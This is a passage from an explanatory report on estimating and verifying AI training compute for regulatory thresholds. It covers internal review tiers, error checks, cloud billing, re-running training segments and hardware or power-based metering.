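A brief test that adds 10^20 FLOP to a reviewed checkpoint of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would then need only an automatic record. The coding experiment described earlier, which adds 3 × 10^23 FLOP to a checkpoint of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would need a careful estimate. A 5% error in the checkpoint's recorded compute is 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the experiment uses, so the engineer should check that record before refining the estimate for the experiment.

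The compute used for all updates since the last full review should be added together. Otherwise, a model could go through 30 updates of 10^22 FLOP each, a total of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, without anyone reviewing it again.

### Whether to count the sweep or the run

In a sweep, a team trains many small models with different settings to find the best settings. Suppose it trains a 1-billion-parameter model 64 times, using 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP each time. The sweep uses 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP in total, but training the 64 models in the same sweep doesn't make any of them more capable.

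The EU's thresholds apply to each model. The AI Office's draft excluded small test runs and hyperparameter tuning if they came before the large pre-training run. The final guidelines exclude work that only teaches people something. That exclusion should cover a hyperparameter sweep at any stage, unless the team averages the models' parameters or stops the weaker runs and continues from copies of the best one.

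For internal review, whether to consider a single run or the whole sweep depends on what the reviewer is checking. If the question is what a model can do, the review should use the compute of the largest single run, including any compute inherited from earlier training. A review of the research plan should cover the whole sweep, since all 64 runs have the same purpose and can be reviewed together.

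### An invented internal scheme

The tiers below are invented to show how the procedure works. Each tier has its own decision rule because the consequences of a mistake differ between tiers.

| Tier | Compute in FLOP | Review | Rule for entering the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 10^21 | Automatic record | – |
| 1 | 10^21 to 10^23 | One person reads the plan | Best estimate |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^25 | Automated capability tests | Over 10% chance |
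| 3 | Above 10^25 | Full capability assessment, security check and decision on notification | Over 5% chance |

The script's estimates have an error range of a factor of two either way. This range is wide enough only if the script includes attention compute for long sequences and counts text generated during reinforcement learning. If the range includes 10^23 or 10^25, an engineer makes a careful estimate. At the 10^21 threshold, the best estimate determines the level of review, so nobody needs to refine it.

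| Planned run | Cheap estimate | Careful estimate | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 9 × 10^20 | Not needed | 0 |
| Brief test on the 3 × 10^24 checkpoint | 10^20 new | Not needed | 0 |
| Sweep of 64 runs | 7.7 × 10^21 for the sweep | Not needed | 1, with one review for all |
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | 9.1 × 10^22 ± 10%; about a 15% chance of crossing | 2 |
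| The 70-billion-parameter plan | 7.6 × 10^24 for pre-training | 9.9 × 10^24 ± 6.5%; 44% chance | 3 |

The Tier 1 estimate includes the sweep because that review concerns the plan. For Tiers 2 and 3, which concern capabilities, the company would use the compute of the largest single run.

The script sends a run to an engineer only if it estimates the run's compute at between 5 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company's runs were spread evenly on a log scale from 10^17 to 10^26 FLOP, about 13% would fall in these ranges. The real share would be much lower because most experiments are small.

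The scheme also needs exceptions that don't depend on compute. A model trained on virus genomes with 10^20 FLOP would be in Tier 0, but the Frontier Model Forum says models trained mainly on biological sequence data may need a closer look at any size.

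## Checking a compute figure that someone else reported

An internal reviewer, auditor or regulator usually receives a total, a few inputs and a short description of the method. *Training Compute Thresholds* warns that developers may report too little compute for a run or not report the run at all. Honest mistakes are also a concern, since even the European Commission's and Epoch AI's published examples contain errors. A reviewer can catch many of these mistakes without further access, and should ask for logs or cloud records only if doubts remain.

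### From the developer's statement alone

The reviewer converts the reported figure to FLOP, then recalculates it from the stated inputs. If the two results differ, their ratio often suggests what the mistake was.

| Stated figure ÷ recalculated figure | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 24 or 1/24 | Confusing hours with days |
| 1/3 | Counting only the forward pass |
| 1/2 | Counting a multiply-add as one operation |
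| 1.16 | Rounding a petaFLOP/s-day up to 10^20 FLOP |
| 1.33 | Including full activation recomputation |
| 2 | Using the peak speed with sparsity, or the FP8 peak for a BF16 run |
| About 2.5 | Using the "GPU utilization" reading from monitoring software as MFU |

The next step is to multiply the number of chips, the training time and each chip's peak speed to find the maximum compute the hardware could have delivered. A reported total above that maximum is impossible. Dividing the reported total by the maximum gives the implied utilization.

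The peak speed has to match the number format used in the run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, for example, lists the H100's FP8 speed, which would double the calculated maximum compute for a BF16 run.

For pre-training, an implied utilization of 15–45% is normal, and anything above 60% needs strong evidence. A very low value deserves just as much attention, because the total may leave out some of the work the chips did. Reinforcement learning can explain a value below 10%, but the developer should then be able to show how many tokens the model generated.

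### A statement that implies 95% utilization

Suppose a developer reports using 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens. The developer also reports using 4,096 H100s for 28 days in BF16. The total matches 6ND, but the chips could have performed at most 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The implied utilization is 95%, more than twice what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, so at least one input must be wrong.

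Knowing how many parameters the model uses on each token may settle whether the reported figure is right. If it is a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters, the correct count is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Utilization is then a normal 38%, and the developer has overstated its compute by a factor of 2.5.

If the model is dense, the operation count stands and the hardware figures are incomplete. At 40% utilization, the run would have needed 6.5 million chip-hours instead of the 2.75 million reported. The developer may have listed only the last of several jobs. This is the more worrying answer, because the total is close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than half of the chip-hours are missing from the statement. (If the run really used FP8, the implied utilization would be 47%, which is high but possible.)

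Energy use can also distinguish these cases. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power draw by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overhead. For a 700-watt H100, this gives about 1.38 kilowatts. At that power, the reported 2.75 million chip-hours would use at most 3.8 gigawatt-hours. If the electricity meter shows 9 gigawatt-hours, the chips probably ran for at least 6.5 million hours. This check works only with a metered figure, not one the provider estimated from compute.

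### From the model's test scores

Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as coding or science. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known, then uses the curves to estimate the compute that corresponds to the new model's scores. To test the method, it leaves out some benchmark results and checks that the estimates remain reasonable. It also adjusts the estimate if it has information about the developer's hardware.

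Curves that relate benchmark score to training compute are hard to use near the top, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. If ten times the compute raises the score on a benchmark from 27% to 73%, a five-point difference near the middle of the curve corresponds to 1.26 times the compute, while the difference between 92% and 97% corresponds to 3.3 times.

Training methods are a bigger problem. Better data, better algorithms and distillation can all raise a model's scores without more compute, so an estimate based on those scores will be too high. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore used only reference models that were about as efficient as Llama 3 or better. This adjustment is difficult when developers keep their methods secret.

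Epoch AI doesn't give a separate margin of error for estimates based on test scores, but a factor of ten either way seems a reasonable minimum. If the scores suggest 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the range is 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26. A developer that reported 10^24 should have to explain the difference, but one that reported 5 × 10^24 would be within the range even if its model was above the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests using test scores for spot checks on models that are supposedly far below a threshold, and the method is hardly precise enough for anything else.

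### Asking for both estimates

The same experts want regulators to require both an architecture-based and a hardware-based estimate from every provider. They would consider a difference of more than a factor of ten implausible and treat it as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then ask for the inputs and a detailed justification.

A tenfold discrepancy is a sensible threshold for suspecting a violation, but given the Commission's 30% margin, a reviewer should ask for an explanation at about twofold. For example, assuming 40% utilization for Reflection's Beam model would overstate its compute threefold, which is too small an error to reach the tenfold threshold.

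Comparing a token-based estimate with a hardware-based one can't detect fraud, because all the information comes from the provider. Suppose a model took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the provider leaves the last 40% of training out of both the token count and the chip-hours. Both estimates come to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so they agree even though both are too low. An honest provider can have the same problem if it calculates utilization from an incorrect parameter count, since the hardware-based estimate then repeats the error in the token-based one. To find such errors, the reviewer needs evidence from another source, such as a saved checkpoint or a cloud bill.

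### With logs and checkpoints

A reviewer with access to the run record can recalculate the compute for a sample of jobs. A few large jobs use most of a cluster's compute, so each job's chance of selection should be proportional to its chip-hours. If jobs with false entries account for 10% of the chip-hours, 29 random draws weighted this way have a 95% chance of including at least one of those jobs (1 − 0.9^29).

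For each job, the number of steps times the seconds per step should roughly match the running time the scheduler recorded. In the four-job example above, job 104 ran 18,000 steps at two seconds each, which is 10.0 hours, and the scheduler recorded 10.2 hours.

Checkpoints provide a separate check on the parameter and token counts. The reviewer can count the parameters in the file and usually read the step number from the saved training state. In that example, the final checkpoint is at step 46,000, which implies about 193 billion tokens. If the developer had reported 150 billion, the reviewer could find the error from the checkpoint.

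A dishonest developer could edit these files, so the strongest check is to repeat some of the training. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training runs, divides a run into segments of a fixed number of steps. For each segment, the developer commits to the starting checkpoint, the batches used and the final weights. The verifier then chooses segments at random, using a number that nobody could have known before the developer committed, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The verifier re-runs those segments and measures how far the resulting weights are from the committed ones, relative to how much the weights changed in the segment.

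Checking a large model's training run by repeating parts of it takes a lot of compute. Re-running 29 of 1,000 segments from a 10^25 FLOP run would take 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly three times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. Re-running 29 of 10,000 shorter segments would take a tenth as much, but the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints. *SciCheck* limits storage by letting the developer delete unselected segments after each pass over the data. That helps little with a language model trained on most of its data only once.

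Repeating the selected segments supports the claim that the reported training took place. It can't show that the developer reported all the training, because a sample drawn from the developer's own list of jobs can't include jobs missing from that list.

### With the cloud provider's records

Many developers rent their chips, and the cloud company has its own records of what they used. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose "compute accounting", which means estimating how much compute a customer has used on a cluster for one or more workloads. They describe two versions:

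- The theoretical estimate applies the hardware formula to billing data, with an assumed utilization. Providers already have this data, and customers can hardly alter it.
- The empirical estimate uses measurements such as chip activity, memory traffic and power draw. It is more precise, but some providers don't collect all of this data, and it is difficult to collect when customers control all the software on a server.

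Both versions give only an upper limit for any one model, because the customer may also have used the chips for other work.

Heim and colleagues illustrate the scale with a customer who wants to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. They estimate that this takes about 60,000 H100s at 34% utilization. At the H100's BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, however, the calculation gives a higher total:

60,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.34 = 1.57 × 10^26 FLOP

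The paper doesn't state a peak speed. Its result implies about 630 TFLOP/s, which doesn't match the chip's peak in either BF16 or FP8. Even the slower plug-in version, at about 756 TFLOP/s, would reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The paper's figure may allow for idle time or be rounded up generously. At 989 TFLOP/s, about 38,000 chips would be enough to cross the threshold, so a cloud provider that looked only at customers with 60,000 or more would miss some who could cross it.

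Billing data is most useful when a reviewer compares it with what the developer reports. Suppose a cloud company billed a developer for 10 million H100-hours, and the developer reports one BF16 training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilization, that run would have used 5.6 million hours. The other 4.4 million could have provided another 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to take the model over the EU's threshold. The reviewer should ask what the chips were used for during those hours.

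*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes this kind of subtraction for whole data centers. Operators would show what their chips had done, partly by re-running samples of the work, until the unexplained capacity was too small for a prohibited run. Activation recomputation complicates this because it could make the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a run declared as 10^25. That example is high, since repeating the whole forward pass adds only a third, but the reviewer has to allow for recomputation before treating the difference as suspicious.

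Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider similar audits of cloud capacity for enforcing US export controls. They believe such audits could start within about a year, but rate them as only moderately effective and relatively invasive. The independent auditors would need government accreditation, and no system for that exists yet. Even physical inspections can fail. They describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial numbers.

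Cloud records are also weaker evidence when the developer owns the data center or has close ties to the company that does. Heim and colleagues warn that the two companies then have a reason to collude, and suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections. Another obstacle for the EU is that about three quarters of data centers are outside Europe. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud company for its records and submit them as proof.

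### What technical proof exists today

No available technology lets a reviewer independently prove how much compute a training run used. Re-running samples of the training can support a minimum and chip-hours can set a maximum, but the reviewer still depends on the developer's records for the figure between those bounds.

The most direct check would be a tamper-resistant operation counter on every chip. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that Nvidia designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

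*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how such a system could total the compute used to train one model. A secure processor beside each chip would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording the computation that produced it. Adding up the receipts from the random starting weights to the final model would give its training compute, including any used to produce a checkpoint it started from. The designers would still have to prevent double counting.

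Confidential computing is further along. The chip encrypts the customer's data and signs a statement of which software it loaded, and outsiders can check that statement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version that also encrypts the links between GPUs in a multi-GPU system. A developer could use this to prove that it ran an approved counting program, but the proof wouldn't reveal training on other machines.

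Measuring electricity from outside the chips avoids relying on the operator's software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports distinguishing training, inference and non-AI work on a single Nvidia H200 with 97% accuracy. This classification doesn't measure how much compute the work used.

Measuring the amount of compute from power draw is much harder, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on A100s to calculate how much work an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. For a cluster that could perform 10^25 FLOP in the declared format during the audit, the upper limit on hidden work was 1.16 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the cluster's declared-format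 capacity because hidden work might use a faster format. One evasion strategy hid at least 4.1 × 10^24 operations. The upper limit fell to 5.9 × 10^23 if the verifier could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions. Power readings are therefore useful as a supplement to re-running the work, but they are a poor replacement.

Other proposals involve monitoring network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes storing a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center, so that the operator could later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches a system that records random samples of the traffic to and from the chips and re-runs the corresponding calculations.

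People still have a large role in proposals for international AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running declared work.

### Confidentiality

Developers may object that a full check would reveal trade secrets. An architecture-based estimate requires the architecture and the amount of training data, which are among the most sensitive details. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that hardware figures reveal less. In the EU, the objection has limited force against the regulator, because the AI Act lets the AI Office request a model's design specifications and compute. It is stronger against outside auditors and cloud companies, which may also work for competitors.

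Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code or data without permission, except to keep their systems running or when the law requires it. They could also lose foreign customers who fear that a government will misuse the information. Heim and colleagues take this fear seriously, citing US surveillance orders to Microsoft and a Chinese law that obliges companies to assist the intelligence services.

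The main reply to privacy concerns is that compute accounting needs only usage data, most of which cloud companies already collect, and only for the few customers large enough to train a frontier model. Privacy laws such as the EU's also protect individuals more than companies. Cloud companies could keep the data themselves and report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

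This reply is convincing for chip-hours but less so for detailed measurements. Heim and colleagues concede that some technical data could expose details of a customer's work, and that tracking one customer's operations by number format would be unusual and would need clear contract terms. An auditor can usually start with monthly chip-hours for each type of chip, which are enough to calculate a ceiling and compare it with the developer's statement. If the two are inconsistent, the auditor can ask for more data.
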